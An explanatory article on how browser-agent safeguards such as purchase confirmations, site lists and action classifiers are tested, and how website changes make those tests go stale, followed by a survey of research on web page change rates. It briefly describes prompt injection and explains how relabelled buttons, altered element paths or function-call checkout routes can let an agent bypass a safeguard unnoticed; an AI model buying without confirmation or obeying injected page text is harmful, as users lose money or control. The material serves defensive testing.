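# How fast websites change, and how often the safeguards of browser agents should be retested

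## What a safeguard test of a browser agent depends on

A browser agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and submits on a user's behalf. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* lists the basic actions as clicking buttons, selecting menus and inserting text into fields. An agent combines these actions to complete a task. For example, when a person asks for a black T-shirt under $30, the agent searches a shop, picks a size, fills in the delivery address and goes to the payment page. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have released agents that work this way.

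When an agent runs the wrong search, it wastes a few seconds at most. Other mistakes, such as placing a wrong order, sending an email or deleting a file, are "challenging to reverse", as OpenAI's *Operator System Card* puts it. Developers therefore add safeguards, which stop the agent or make it ask before it takes an action that is hard or impossible to undo. A safeguard test measures how often a safeguard works. The tester writes test cases, each with one task on one website and a defined correct outcome (for instance, "the agent asks before it places the order"), runs them all and counts the passes. The count depends on the agent, the safeguard and the websites as they were that day. Websites keep changing, and this drift can make the count wrong even if nobody has changed the agent.

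### Kinds of safeguard

The most familiar safeguard is confirmation, in which the agent waits for the user's approval before acting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator*, the announcement of an early browser agent, the agent should ask before any significant action, such as submitting an order or sending an email. Johann Rehberger later extracted Operator's system prompt (the instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation), and Willison published the relevant lines in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. Operator had to confirm "before the final step of any task with external side effects", but was not supposed to ask when it was only adding items to a cart. OpenAI still uses much the same approach. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes training the model to follow a written confirmation policy, which outside developers can adapt for their own products.

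A cruder safeguard is a list of addresses. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) explains that Google's Chrome browser checks each site the agent is about to open against a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals, and asks the user before opening one on the list. Anthropic's browser extension blocks adult sites and known piracy sites outright and asks permission on financial sites. Anthropic admits in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that it has probably not captured every site in these categories.

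Developers also use classifiers, which are separate models or programs that rate the risk of each action before the agent carries it out. These classifiers differ in what they can see. Chrome's, the User Alignment Critic, receives only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered page content, so that a malicious page cannot mislead it directly. The automated check in Anthropic's extension can see the latest screenshot.

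Finally, the agent can hand control to the user, as Operator did for passwords and payment details. Operator also had a "Watch Mode" for sensitive contexts such as a logged-in email account. Operator's successor, ChatGPT agent, kept this mode, in which the agent stops working when the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). Anthropic goes further and forbids some actions in every mode, including purchases and permanent deletions, according to its *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*.

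Developers revise these arrangements quite often. When Anthropic began its pilot in August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the extension would block financial services; now it asks permission. A test case from the pilot with "blocked" as its correct outcome would fail today even if no bank had changed its website. This kind of staleness is easy to manage because the developer knows when it has changed its own product. OpenAI reported that it reran its confirmation test in May 2025 because it was putting a new model behind Operator. Changes to websites are harder to track because shops don't notify agent developers when they rebuild their checkouts.

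### What developers have published

The published results look good at first sight. The table gives the main figures from 2025 and 2026, including two that OpenAI published with its GPT-6 Astra model, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic's figure concerns prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page to redirect the agent. This danger differs from an honest mistake by the agent, though some safeguards protect against both.

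| Source | What the developer measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | How often the agent asked before an action that required it | 91.0% overall, 99.9% for high-stakes messages, 100% for financial transactions |
| Parker, Chrome, December 2025 | Attacks from machine-generated malicious sites | No figure |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Score on confirmation tests (1.00 is perfect) | 0.94 in general, 0.98 for high-stakes messages, 1.00 for financial transactions |
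| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra system card, September 2026 | Unauthorized transactions in deliberately difficult tasks | 6.8% without the confirmation policy, 4.3% with it |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra announcement, September 2026 | Failures on an internal computer-use safety benchmark | 2.4%, or 1.8% with a second model reviewing actions |
| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome, undated | Successful prompt injections | Under 0.08% |

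None of these documents gives the date of the test or names the websites. The Astra system card comes closest to naming them, as it lists the kinds of application involved: messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. A publication date shows the latest day the test could have happened, but Anthropic's page doesn't have one.

The missing detail matters because the score depends heavily on the pages used in the test. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored a perfect 1.00 on financial transactions. Five months later OpenAI reported that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, with its confirmation policy switched on, made unauthorized transactions at a rate of 7.4%. The difference probably reflects harder tasks rather than a worse model. OpenAI had built the later tasks to be adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions, and a real shop can acquire some of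 those features in an ordinary redesign. The confirmation policy also made a large difference in the later test, where GPT-5.6 Sol's rate without it was 38.0%.

Some of the tests may not have used live websites. Google generated sandboxed sites for its Chrome tests, and OpenAI describes its system-card results as coming from "an offline setting" unless noted, which leaves it unclear whether the agent acted on real sites or on copies. A test on copies can be repeated next year under exactly the same conditions. But as the original site changes, the copy represents it less accurately, and rerunning the test won't reveal the difference. OpenAI warns in the same card that the tests it builds from user conversations "reflect a particular point in time", a warning that would apply equally to tests on websites.

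### One purchase, and what each safeguard reads

To see where drift gets in, follow the T-shirt through an imaginary shop.

The agent opens the shop's home page. A list-based safeguard checks the **address** against its list, finds no match and lets the agent through. Changes to the shop's pages won't affect that result, but a move to a new domain might. Addresses matter again at checkout, where the card form is often in a frame loaded from a payment company. Chrome limits the agent to origins (roughly, a site's protocol and domain) that a separate check has judged relevant to the task. In the full design that Parker describes, the agent cannot see frames from any other origin. Switching to another payment company can therefore change what the agent sees, even if human shoppers notice no difference.

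When the agent clicks "Add to cart" on a product page, Operator's instructions say it should not ask for confirmation, because this is an intermediate step. The safeguard depends on the **order of steps**, because the model has to recognize which click is the last one before payment. This is fairly easy in a conventional shop, where the cart, address and payment pages come after the product page. Suppose the shop then adds a "Buy now" button beside "Add to cart", and clicking it immediately charges a stored card. The final step now comes several pages earlier, and an agent that treats the product page as harmless may buy the item without asking.

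Next the agent has to log in to the shop. Chrome prompts the user before it signs in with a saved password, and for this the browser has to find the right **elements**, the individual fields and buttons in the page's markup (its HTML code, which the browser turns into a tree called the DOM). Rules that a company writes for its own agent can break more easily. For example, a rule might forbid any click on the element at a particular path, such as the second button in the third block of the checkout form. If a developer at the shop wraps the form in one more container, the path no longer leads to any element, and the rule stops protecting anything even though the page looks the same.

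On the payment page, a classifier that works from a description of the action may read the text of the "Place order" button. Parker does not specify which metadata Chrome's critic receives, but if the label is included, changing it to "Continue" removes the clearest sign that the click costs money. A classifier that works from a screenshot would not notice new markup under an unchanged design, but a visual change, such as a pop-up that covers the total, could affect it.

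Sometimes an agent no longer has to click a button. *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser Agents* (Southern, 2026) reports that Shopify, whose software runs the checkouts of many shops, extended its WebMCP tools to checkout in September 2026. WebMCP lets a website offer an agent functions to call instead of buttons to click. The agent can update the checkout and place the order once the buyer has confirmed. A safeguard that waits for a click on "Place order" will not trigger when the agent uses these functions, and a test run in August, before the change, would not have covered this route.

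### Three ways for a test case to go stale

When a tester reruns the T-shirt case after some months, the shop may have dropped the product or put a captcha in front of the login, so that the case can no longer run. The test then has one fewer working case until the tester repairs or replaces it. This failure is easy to notice because the agent never reaches the checkout.

A page can also change without changing the test result. For example, a shop may have new colours and a new menu, but the agent still finds its way and asks before placing the order, as it did last time. The case is still good for the test, though someone who compared only the old and new pages would call it out of date.

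The third possibility is that the case runs but the safeguard now behaves differently. If the agent asks the user more often than it used to, the user loses a little time. If it has stopped asking, the safeguard has failed. This is the only safety failure among the three outcomes, and it is also the one most likely to go unnoticed. The agent still buys the T-shirt, so the task is logged as a success and a user who wanted the T-shirt has no reason to complain. People discover the fault when the agent buys the wrong thing or when somebody reruns the test.

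The validity of a safeguard test is the share of its cases that would still give their recorded result if the tester reran them today. A case that no longer runs gives no result, so it lowers validity just as a changed result does. It is useful to record the two separately. If two of 100 cases no longer run and eight give a different result, validity is 90%, and the eight changes in behaviour need attention. If ten cases no longer run and the rest give their old results, validity is also 90%, but there may be no safety problem.

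### Change rate, survival and half-life

To say how fast validity falls, one needs a rate. The change rate, written λ, is the expected number of changes per unit of time. It can refer to pages or elements; for test cases, only a change that makes the recorded result invalid counts. If λ stays constant and changes strike independently of each other, the share of cases that remain valid after time t is

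S(t) = e^(−λt)

This is the survival function. The same fraction of the remaining cases drops out in every month, so the absolute losses are largest at the start. The half-life is the time at which S(t) reaches one half:

half-life = ln 2 / λ ≈ 0.693 / λ

If the tester in the example above came back after three months and found 10% of the cases invalid, then e^(−3λ) = 0.9, which gives λ = −ln(0.9) / 3 ≈ 0.035 per month and a half-life of about 20 months. After a year, roughly 66% of the cases would still be valid. A straight line through the same observation would put the halfway point at 15 months, which is too early because fewer cases become invalid each month as the number of valid cases shrinks.

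The half-life estimate of twenty months is imprecise. With ten invalid cases out of 100, the usual 95% interval for the true share runs from about 5.5% to 17.4%, so the half-life could be anywhere from 11 to 37 months. Even that range assumes that cases become invalid independently, which is often untrue. When a shop replaces its checkout, every case on that shop can become invalid at once, so ten invalid cases may be evidence of only one redesign.

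## How repeated page visits become a rate of change

Most methods for measuring λ come from research on search engines. A search engine keeps copies of web pages, and its crawler (the program that downloads them) has to revisit the pages before too many copies are out of date. Websites rarely publish a record of their edits, so researchers download a set of pages at intervals, compare each version with the one before, and convert the resulting sequence of "changed" and "unchanged" results into a rate.

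For *Crawling the Web*, a Stanford dissertation, Cho (2001) visited 720,000 pages from 270 popular sites daily for four months. In *A Large-Scale Study of the Evolution of Web Pages*, Fetterly, Manasse and colleagues (2004) downloaded 151 million pages, then tried to fetch each one ten more times, about a week apart. The two studies define a change differently, which alone can greatly affect the measured rate.

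### Comparing two versions of a page

Cho compared **checksums**, which are short numbers computed from a whole file. Altering a single character almost always alters the checksum, but the checksum doesn't show how much of the file has changed. According to Fetterly and colleagues, Cho's checksum covered the markup as well as the text, so a new advertisement counted as much as a rewritten page. They also cite Sun and colleagues, who downloaded 100,000 pages twice in immediate succession. Sun's team compared only the sizes of the pages and the number and sizes of their embedded images and frames, yet 40% of the pages differed, more than editors could plausibly have changed between downloads.

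Fetterly and colleagues wanted to know how much a page had changed. They stripped out the markup and cut the remaining text into overlapping sequences of five words, called **shingles**. The similarity of two versions is the number of distinct shingles they share, divided by the number of distinct shingles in the two versions together. With shingles of k words, each word belongs to k of them. Replacing one word on a page of n words therefore removes k shingles and adds k new ones, which leaves a similarity of

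(n − k) / (n + k)

if neither word occurs anywhere else on the page.

The **Dice coefficient** measures the word overlap between two versions of a page, ignoring word order. It is twice the number of distinct words they share, divided by the sum of their distinct word counts. Comparing **element trees** means matching the elements in the two versions' DOM trees and counting those added, removed or moved. The simplest form compares only the tags, not the text.

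Suppose the checkout page of the imaginary T-shirt shop has 500 words, 250 of them distinct, and no repeated shingles. The table shows how each method would score four possible changes, with 1.000 meaning the two versions are identical.

| Change to the checkout page | Checksum | Five-word shingles | Dice coefficient | Element tree (tags only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New session number in a hidden field | Changed | 1.000 | 1.000 | Same |
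| Button label "Pay" becomes "Continue" | Changed | 0.980 | 0.996 | Same |
| Extra container around the form | Changed | 1.000 | 1.000 | Changed |
| Two neighbouring paragraphs swap places | Changed | 0.953 | 1.000 | Same |

The new label could mislead a safeguard that reads button text, while the swapped paragraphs are probably harmless. Yet the swap lowers the shingle similarity more. If the shop's developers stored the label in an attribute of the button's tag, stripping the markup would remove the label, and the shingle similarity would be 1.000. The extra container changes only the checksum and the tree, but it can disable a rule tied to an element path.

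Researchers often set a threshold to ignore minor changes. Grimes and O'Brien (2008), in *Microscale Evolution of Web Pages*, used simhash, a fingerprint that differs by only a few bits between pages with similar content, and counted a change only if six or more bits differed. Such a threshold can filter out a new button label as easily as an updated visitor counter.

A narrow definition of change works better for a tester. In *Modeling Updates of Scholarly Webpages Using Archived Data*, Jayawardana, Nwala and colleagues (2020) counted only new links because they wanted to know when academics add publications to their homepages. Someone testing a safeguard might count only changes to the payment button's label and path. Cho points out that the statistics that follow work for any definition, as long as the tester can detect the change reliably.

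### The Poisson model

To get from yes-or-no observations to a rate, most studies assume that changes follow a Poisson process, a standard model for random events such as telephone calls. It rests on the same assumptions as the survival function, a constant λ and independent changes, and gives the probability of exactly k changes in time t:

P(k) = (λt)^k e^(−λt) / k!

For k = 0, this is the survival function. The model also implies that a page is equally likely to change tomorrow whether it last changed yesterday or a month ago.

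Cho tested the model by grouping pages with the same average interval between changes, such as 10 days, and plotting the individual intervals. They fell close to the exponential curve that the model predicts. But daily visits couldn't test the model on pages that change several times a day, and four months was too short for pages that rarely change, which may well include checkout forms. Avrachenkov, Patil and Thoppe's *Online Algorithms for Estimating Change Rates of Web Pages* (2021) used the exact time of every edit to one frequently edited Wikipedia page over five months, and these edits also fitted the model. But one page is weak evidence, especially about pages that rarely change.

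### Why counting changes gives too low a rate

Dividing the number of observed changes by the observation time underestimates a page's rate of change, because several changes between two visits look like one. *Estimation of Web Page Change Rates* (Grimes and Ford, 2008) gives the example of a page that changes seven times. A crawler that visits at a fixed interval records six changes, and one that visits half as often records four.

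Under the Poisson model, a visit finds a change with probability 1 − e^(−r), where r is the expected number of changes between two visits. The naive estimate therefore settles at 1 − e^(−r) changes per interval instead of r. For r = 1, that is 0.63. For r = 2, as when a page changes weekly and the crawler visits every two weeks, the estimate is 57% too low. More visits at the same spacing don't help, because the crawler still misses the same share of changes. Cho calculates that a crawler has to visit about five times per change to keep the error below 10%.

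Cho's correction starts from the visits that found no change. Their expected share is e^(−r), so r is minus the logarithm of that share. If X of n visits showed a change, the estimate would be −ln((n − X)/n), which becomes infinite when every visit shows one. Cho therefore added 0.5 to both numbers:

r̂ = −ln((n − X + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

The value 0.5 comes from an approximation that makes the estimate nearly correct on average when r is small. Cho later published the method with Hector Garcia-Molina, and other researchers usually credit it to both.

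If a crawler visits a page daily for ten days and finds a change on six visits, the naive estimate is 6/10 = 0.6 changes a day. The corrected estimate is −ln(4.5/10.5) ≈ 0.85 a day, or one change every 28 hours instead of every 40. With only ten visits, the 95% interval for the share of visits with a change is wide, from about 31% to 83%, which corresponds to 0.37 to 1.8 changes a day.

Cho also tested the correction on real pages where daily visits had probably caught nearly every change. A simulated crawler then visited these pages only once a week. For 83% of them, the corrected estimate was closer than the naive estimate to the rate measured from daily visits. The correction reduced the average bias from more than 35% to about 15%.

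The formula is unreliable when every visit shows a change or none does. If all ten visits show a change, it gives −ln(0.5/10.5) ≈ 3.0 changes per interval, whether the page changed three times a day or three hundred. If no visit shows a change, it gives zero, which implies an infinite half-life on the basis of only ten days of visits. Grimes and Ford address a similar problem by adding two invented observations to every page's history, one interval with a change and one without. They choose the lengths of these intervals to fit the rates in a large sample of other pages, so the estimate for a new page starts at a typical rate and moves away from it as real observations come in. A tester could use the same method for a checkout that has not changed during the visits, preferably with a sample of other checkouts.

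Spacing the visits well also helps. For ten visits to a page that changes about once a week, Cho recommends one visit every ten days, which takes about three months in total. Daily visits would mostly find no change and leave the estimated rate very uncertain.

### Irregular visits and archived copies

Crawlers can't always keep to a schedule, because servers are slow or limit the number of requests. With irregular visits, a change that appears after one hour is stronger evidence of a high rate than one that appears after ten. Cho therefore uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the λ that makes the observed pattern most probable. That λ solves

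Σ c_i / (e^(λc_i) − 1) = Σ u_j

where the c_i are the lengths of the intervals with a change and the u_j are the lengths of those without. In Cho's example, a crawler makes four visits in 20 hours. It finds changes after intervals of 6 and 3 hours and none after intervals of 4 and 7 hours. The solution is about 0.13 changes an hour, or 2.67 in 20 hours, compared with the two that the crawler saw.

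The same method works on old copies of pages. Jayawardana and colleagues applied it to 19,977 academic homepages in the Internet Archive. For 80% of these, the median gap between copies was between 20 and 127 days. A tester could use the archive to get years of history for a shop's public pages without waiting. However, the equation treats the timing of visits as unrelated to the changes, while the archive's schedule depends partly on the kind of page. If the archive visits pages more often when they are busy, the estimate could be wrong.

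Newer methods mainly save computing time. A search engine that uses maximum likelihood has to solve the equation again after every visit, for every page. Avrachenkov and colleagues propose three "online" estimators that simply update the previous result. They assume that the crawler visits at random times with a known average rate p. The simplest estimate is

λ̂ = pX / (n + α − X)

where α can be 1 and prevents division by zero. Their second estimator stores only the current estimate. After a visit with a change it adds a fraction of p, and after a visit without one it subtracts the same fraction of the estimate itself. The third adds a momentum term, which carries over part of the last adjustment and speeds things up when the page changes much faster than the crawler visits. In their experiments the estimators performed about as well as maximum likelihood.

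A tester with a few hundred pages doesn't need the speed but should pay attention to the assumption about timing. Suppose six of ten visits show a change, as before, but the visits come at random times averaging one a day. With α = 1 the formula gives 6/(10 + 1 − 6) = 1.2 changes a day, compared with 0.85 for regular visits. The estimate is higher because random visits often fall close together, and the long gaps between the others can each hide several changes. Random visits also make the naive estimate worse. An earlier paper, *Change Rate Estimation and Optimal Freshness in Web Page Crawling* (Avrachenkov, Patil and Thoppe, 2020), proves that the naive estimate then converges to pλ/(p + λ), which is half the true rate if the page changes as often as the crawler visits.

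### Where the model fails

People edit websites mostly during the day and on weekdays, and software often publishes on the hour. Grimes and O'Brien crawled 29,000 fast-changing pages every hour and found fewer updates at night and at weekends. Many intervals between changes were exactly 24 hours long, and nearly 20% of pages fitted a regular hourly pattern better than a Poisson process. They call the case for the Poisson model "somewhat inconclusive" because few pages were strictly consistent with it, but only a small portion differed significantly.

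The correction makes the estimate worse for a page that changes on a fixed schedule. Suppose a shop posts a new offer every midnight and the crawler visits every noon. All ten visits show a change, so the naive estimate is one change a day, which is correct. The corrected estimate is three times the true rate. In Cho's simulations of departures from the Poisson model, the corrected estimator was less biased in every case, but the simulations covered only intervals somewhat more or less regular than the model assumes.

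Bursts of changes are harder to handle. A team that relaunches a checkout might edit it ten times in one week and then leave it alone for a year. The average time between changes would be about five weeks, but a safeguard test run just before the relaunch would be out of date within days, while one run just after it could stay valid for most of the year. A team can instead estimate a separate rate for each period. *Look back, look around* (Dang, Bucur and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment on 27,000 frequently accessed pages in which this gave smaller errors than a constant rate.

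Jayawardana and colleagues found fewer short intervals between updates to academic homepages than the Poisson model predicts, whereas bursts would produce more. Their method may have contributed to this result, because they dated each update to the midpoint between two archived copies. When copies are weeks apart, two updates cannot appear to be only a day apart.

A tester's most serious error is to pool fast and slow pages. If half the pages in a sample change every 2 days on average and the other half every 500 days, the average rate is 0.251 changes a day. A single Poisson process with that rate would leave about 0.05% of pages unchanged after 30 days, but the true figure is 47% because nearly all the slow pages are still the same. The tester should calculate e^(−λt) for each page, or for each group of similar pages, and average the results.

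Real samples can be almost this divided. Dang and colleagues describe a study by Santos and colleagues, who downloaded pages about Ebola or films daily for 30 days. Almost all the pages changed either on at least 90% of visits or on at most 10%. Dang and colleagues caution that the study may have counted changes in dynamic content such as advertisements, so some pages that seemed to change often may rarely change apart from that content.

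### Which pages the researchers chose

A breadth-first crawl starts at one page, follows all its links, then follows the links on those pages, and so on. Fetterly and colleagues used this method, starting at Yahoo!'s home page, to reduce the bias of earlier samples. They acknowledge that it favours pages with a high PageRank, roughly those that many important pages link to. Cho started from the home pages of popular sites and took up to 3,000 pages from each site. This probably favours pages that change more often, since another study in Dang and colleagues' review found, in a small sample of 100 pages, that pages deeper in a site change less often.

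Other researchers have sampled pages that people actually visit, which are closer to what a browser agent will encounter. Adar and colleagues monitored 55,000 pages drawn from the browsing of 612,000 toolbar users and found that 34% stayed the same for five weeks. Dang and colleagues warn that such a sample leans towards pages that change. Elsas and colleagues studied two million pages from a collection for testing search engines and found no significant change in 62% of them over ten weeks. Fewer pages should remain unchanged over a longer period, so the choice of pages may explain part of the gap. But Elsas's team also ignored small changes, and the published percentages aren't enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

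None of these samples is a good match for the pages where safeguards matter most. Fetterly and colleagues excluded pages served over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that shops use for logins and payments. An ordinary crawler also follows links without logging in or adding anything to a cart, so it is much more likely to record a change to a product page than to a payment form.

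## How often the content of web pages changes

Most published figures on page changes come from four crawls, the oldest by Cho and the newest from 2007. In autumn 2002, Ntoulas, Cho and Olston began a year of weekly downloads from 154 popular sites for *What’s New on the Web?* (2004). Fetterly's team started a much larger crawl a month later. For *The Web Changes Everything* (2009), Adar, Teevan and colleagues made hourly downloads of pages that people had visited.

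| Crawl | Dates | Pages and schedule | Share without any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cho | February to June 1999 | 720,000 pages on 270 sites, daily | About 60% after a week, 50% after 50 days |
| Ntoulas and colleagues | October 2002 to October 2003 | 4.4 million pages in an average week, weekly | About 50% of the pages that lasted the whole year |
| Fetterly and colleagues | November 2002 to February 2003 | 151 million pages, 11 weekly rounds | 65.2% of pairs of downloads a week apart |
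| Adar and colleagues | Five weeks in 2007 | 55,000 pages, hourly | 34% over the five weeks |

In the last column, half the pages in one sample stayed unchanged for a year, while two thirds of another sample changed within five weeks. Much of this difference comes from what each team counted, but a tester first needs to know how large the changes were.

### Frequent changes, mostly small

Cho's two figures show that pages don't all change at the same rate. If every page had a half-life of 50 days, about 9% would have changed in the first week, but 40% did. The sample must have contained many fast pages, nearly all of which changed within days, and many slow ones that took months. Ntoulas's team found the same split over a longer period. Of the pages present in every weekly download, about half never changed, and about 15% changed between each download and the next.

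Fetterly's team also measured how much each page had changed. Of the pairs of downloads a week apart, 9.2% differed only outside the text, most likely in the markup. About a quarter had different text, and most of those differences were small. In a given week, only about 3% of pages changed so much that at most a third of the sampled five-word sequences remained.

Ntoulas and colleagues measured changes by TF.IDF cosine distance, which comes from search ranking and runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with nothing in common. It gives little weight to words that occur on many pages. 65% of changes scored below 0.05, and the team attributed many of these to advertisements, visitor counters and "last updated" lines. Search engines can ignore such changes, but a change that matters to a browser agent, such as a new label on a payment button, would also score low.

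The first and last versions of the pages that changed every week differed by only about 30%, even though each weekly change affected about 17% of the page on average. This was because the same parts kept changing, such as the weather, share prices or the day's news. If each change had affected a random part of the text, almost nothing of the original would have remained after 50 weeks. Pages that changed in 30 to 40 of the weeks had smaller changes, of 5 to 10% each, but successive changes affected different parts. After a year, these pages differed from their first version by more than 50% on average.

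A tester who ranks shops by how often their pages change could therefore put them in the wrong order. Olston and Pandey found something similar in pages they downloaded every two days in 2006. According to the Princeton lecture notes *Characteristics of change for Web pages*, they found no strong correlation between how long pieces of text stayed on a page and how often the page changed.

### The change curve

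Among the pages that changed during the five weeks, Adar and colleagues found a mean of 123 hours, or about five days, between changes. They also measured how similar the first version of each page was to every later version. A plot of this similarity against the time since the first download is the page's **change curve**.

A typical page's similarity to its first version falls at first and then levels off. It falls as short-lived content, such as headlines and offers, is replaced. Once all of that original content is gone, only the menus, headings and standing text still match the first version. Similarity leveled off after 145 hours on average, with a median of 92 hours. The mean is higher because some pages take much longer than most to replace their short-lived content.

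Suppose the home page of the imaginary T-shirt shop has 300 distinct words, of which 240 belong to the frame and 60 to special offers. The shop replaces the offers one by one over six days, always with new words. The Dice coefficient between the first version and the current one then falls from 1.0 to

2 × 240 / (300 + 300) = 0.8

and stays there. After ten days it is 0.8, and after three months it is still 0.8 if nobody has touched the frame. A tester who had watched only the first six days and drawn a straight line through the result would expect the page to have nothing in common with its first version after a month.

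For a safeguard test, the flat part of the curve matters more. The agent mostly relies on the frame to find the cart and recognize the last step before payment, so a slow decline after the bend would be a better sign of trouble than the steep fall before it. Five weeks is too short to measure a slow decline. If a shop redesigns its pages every two years, a five-week crawl has only about a 5% chance of catching a redesign. Ntoulas's team downloaded pages weekly for a year, but they measured changes in words, and a redesign can move every button on a page without changing many words.

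### Two visits at the same moment

Sun found, by downloading pages twice in a row, that they can differ when almost no time has passed. When Adar and colleagues requested two copies of each page at the same time, the copies differed for 11.5% of the pages, often because the server had inserted different advertisements.

Newer evidence comes mostly from studies of online tracking, which need several browsers to receive the same page. *Trackers Bounce Back* (2022) describes a crawler that opens a page in three synchronized browsers and looks for an element that all three can click. It couldn't find one at 7.6% of steps. The crawler needed only one shared element, which could sit at a different height on each copy, so two copies of a shop's page could easily pass while showing different offers. The figure therefore doesn't show that pages have become more consistent since 2007.

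The variation also depends heavily on the site. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) counted the requests a browser makes while loading a page, for files such as scripts, images and advertisements. Three loads of one question page on a developer site took between 421 and 1,123 requests, probably because of the timing of advertising auctions, while a forum took exactly six every time. The sites with the most advertising varied most.

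A tester can measure this background variation by loading each page twice at the same moment. If a share d of pages differs between simultaneous loads and a share D differs after a month, a rough estimate of the share that has really changed is

(D − d) / (1 − d)

With D = 40% and d = 12%, the formula gives about 32%. It assumes that pages with rotating content are no more likely than other pages to have real edits. They probably are more likely, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

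An even better method is to identify which parts of the page vary and leave them out of the comparison. *UA-Radar* (2023) did this to study whether websites serve different pages to different browsers, and found that the browser's declared identity had only a marginal effect on the remaining content. A tester can therefore probably monitor ordinary pages with a different browser from the agent's, as long as the site doesn't block that browser.

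None of these filters accounts for deliberate experiments. If a shop shows half its visitors a new checkout, two simultaneous test runs can give different safeguard results, both correct. The tester would need to repeat the case several times to notice this.

### Why the crawls disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from confusing pages with pairs of downloads. *Change Detection and Notification of Webpages* (2019), a survey of the field, reports that about 65% of the pages in the crawl by Fetterly's team did not change over the eleven weeks. But the team's figure of 65.2% is the share of pairs of successive downloads that showed no change. The share of pages that stayed the same through all ten intervals would be only about 1.4% if every page had the same chance of changing each week, and about 65% if the same pages changed every time. The true share is somewhere between the two, and probably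 well above 1.4%, since past changes were an excellent predictor of future ones. The survey's mistake matters to anyone who wants to estimate a half-life, because it makes the web look far more stable than the data can show.

The two checksum results are close over one week. About 40% of Cho's pages changed, compared with 34.8% of the pairs in the later crawl. Cho's choice of popular sites may explain the remaining difference.

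Ntoulas's and Adar's results differ for several reasons. Adar's hourly crawls would catch an offer that appeared on Tuesday and was gone by Wednesday, which Ntoulas's weekly crawls could miss. Ntoulas's team also downloaded nearly every page it could reach on most of its sites, including old pages that few people read. The 50% figure covers only pages that were still there at every download, so it leaves out the more than half of the original pages that disappeared during the year.

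Similar methods can give quite different results. According to the Princeton notes, Kim and colleagues downloaded pages from 34,000 Korean sites every two days for 100 days in early 2004. About 64% of pages on famous sites and 66% of pages on randomly chosen sites never changed during the crawl, whereas half of Cho's pages had changed after 50 days. Popularity can't explain much of this difference, because the results for famous and random Korean sites were so alike.

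Automatically generated text can distort even a very large sample. Fetterly and colleagues found that a single machine served 1.03 million addresses on 116,654 host names. To attract search engines, it filled the pages with random phrases, which changed on each request. After the team removed this machine and 77 similar ones, the share of page pairs with no text in common fell by half. A tester is unlikely to include spam sites, but a shop's "customers also bought" panel also produces new text at each visit, on a smaller scale, without any change to the shop.

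### Measurements since 2015

No team appears to have repeated any of the four crawls at full scale. Newer studies cover narrower samples, and the companies with the best data publish little of it.

The closest successor is *A First Study on Temporal Dynamics of Topics on the Web* (Santos, Pasini and Freire, 2016), a small study that followed about 50,000 pages on Ebola and films for four weeks, starting in December 2015. It compared only the pages' text, including text in advertisements and menus. Depending on the topic, 18% or 33% of pages never changed, and 29% or 25% changed at every visit. On average, a daily visit found new text 47% of the time for one topic and 37% for the other. In the 2002 crawl by Fetterly's team, only about 26% of pairs of page versions a week apart had different text. The samples are too different to compare directly, but these results suggest that text now changes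 more often than the old figures imply.

The largest recent study covers news. GDELT, a project that monitors online news around the world, began in August 2018 to download every article again after a day and after a week. GDELT's *Looking Back On Four Months Of The Global Difference Graph* gives the results for 88 million articles:

| After one week | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| HTML exactly the same | 4.6% |
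| Title or body text changed | 19.5% |
| Address led to a different one | 2.6% |
| Article deleted | 1.5% |

So roughly 95% of the pages had changed in some way, but in about four out of five cases the article itself was the same. The changes were elsewhere on the page, for example in a list of popular stories or a footer. Even 19.5% may be too high, because the software sometimes fails to separate the article from its surroundings and then counts a change to the article that never happened. GDELT gives the example of a "last updated" line within the body text that counts the hours since publication.

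In 2002, by comparison, 65.2% of downloads were identical after a week. The drop from 65.2% to 4.6% is probably too large to be explained by the choice of sites alone, although news sites carry more changing material than most and new articles attract corrections. About 81% of the text changes came within the first day.

Companies that run crawlers or deliver web pages have far more data, but their figures are hard to turn into a rate. Cloudflare's *Crawler Hints* (2021) reported that 53% of visits by search engines and other useful bots were to pages that had not changed since the bot's last visit. The sample is very broad, since Cloudflare delivers pages for more than one in six websites, but the announcement doesn't give the time between visits. Under the Poisson model, 53% unchanged means a half-life of about 1.1 visit intervals, which would be about 26 hours if the bots came daily and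 33 days if they came every 30 days. Search engines also visit pages according to how often they expect them to change, so the figure depends on their schedules as much as on how often pages change.

The data set that Microsoft released with Kolobov, Lubetzky and colleagues (2019) covers about 18 million addresses, which Bing's crawler visited roughly once a day for 14 weeks in 2017. Bing used templates to pick out particular facts, such as the time of an event, and counted a change only if those facts differed or the page had become unavailable or available again. This measure is close to what a tester wants because it ignores the rest of the page. But the researchers dropped every address that never changed in that period, so the data can't show how common stable pages are.

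Common Crawl, a foundation that publishes a free archive of web pages, reports the number of pages, repeat visits and distinct contents in each crawl, but not how often pages change. A rate calculated from the archive could be misleading, because the crawler visits pages less and less often if they change slowly or never, so pages that change quickly are overrepresented among those with many copies (Common Crawl, 2026). The HTTP Archive, which regularly records how websites load, offers even less information about change rates. A thread on its forum, *Resource Churn Across Crawls*, compares the modification dates of individual files in two crawls from August 2013.

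*WebInsight Data Repository* (Kadkhodaei, 2022) provides more than 230 attributes, including text size and page length, for each of 384,325 web addresses over ten consecutive weeks. Dang and colleagues used these data to predict new links. The data could also provide a new estimate of how often the length of a page changes, though this would miss edits that leave the length the same.

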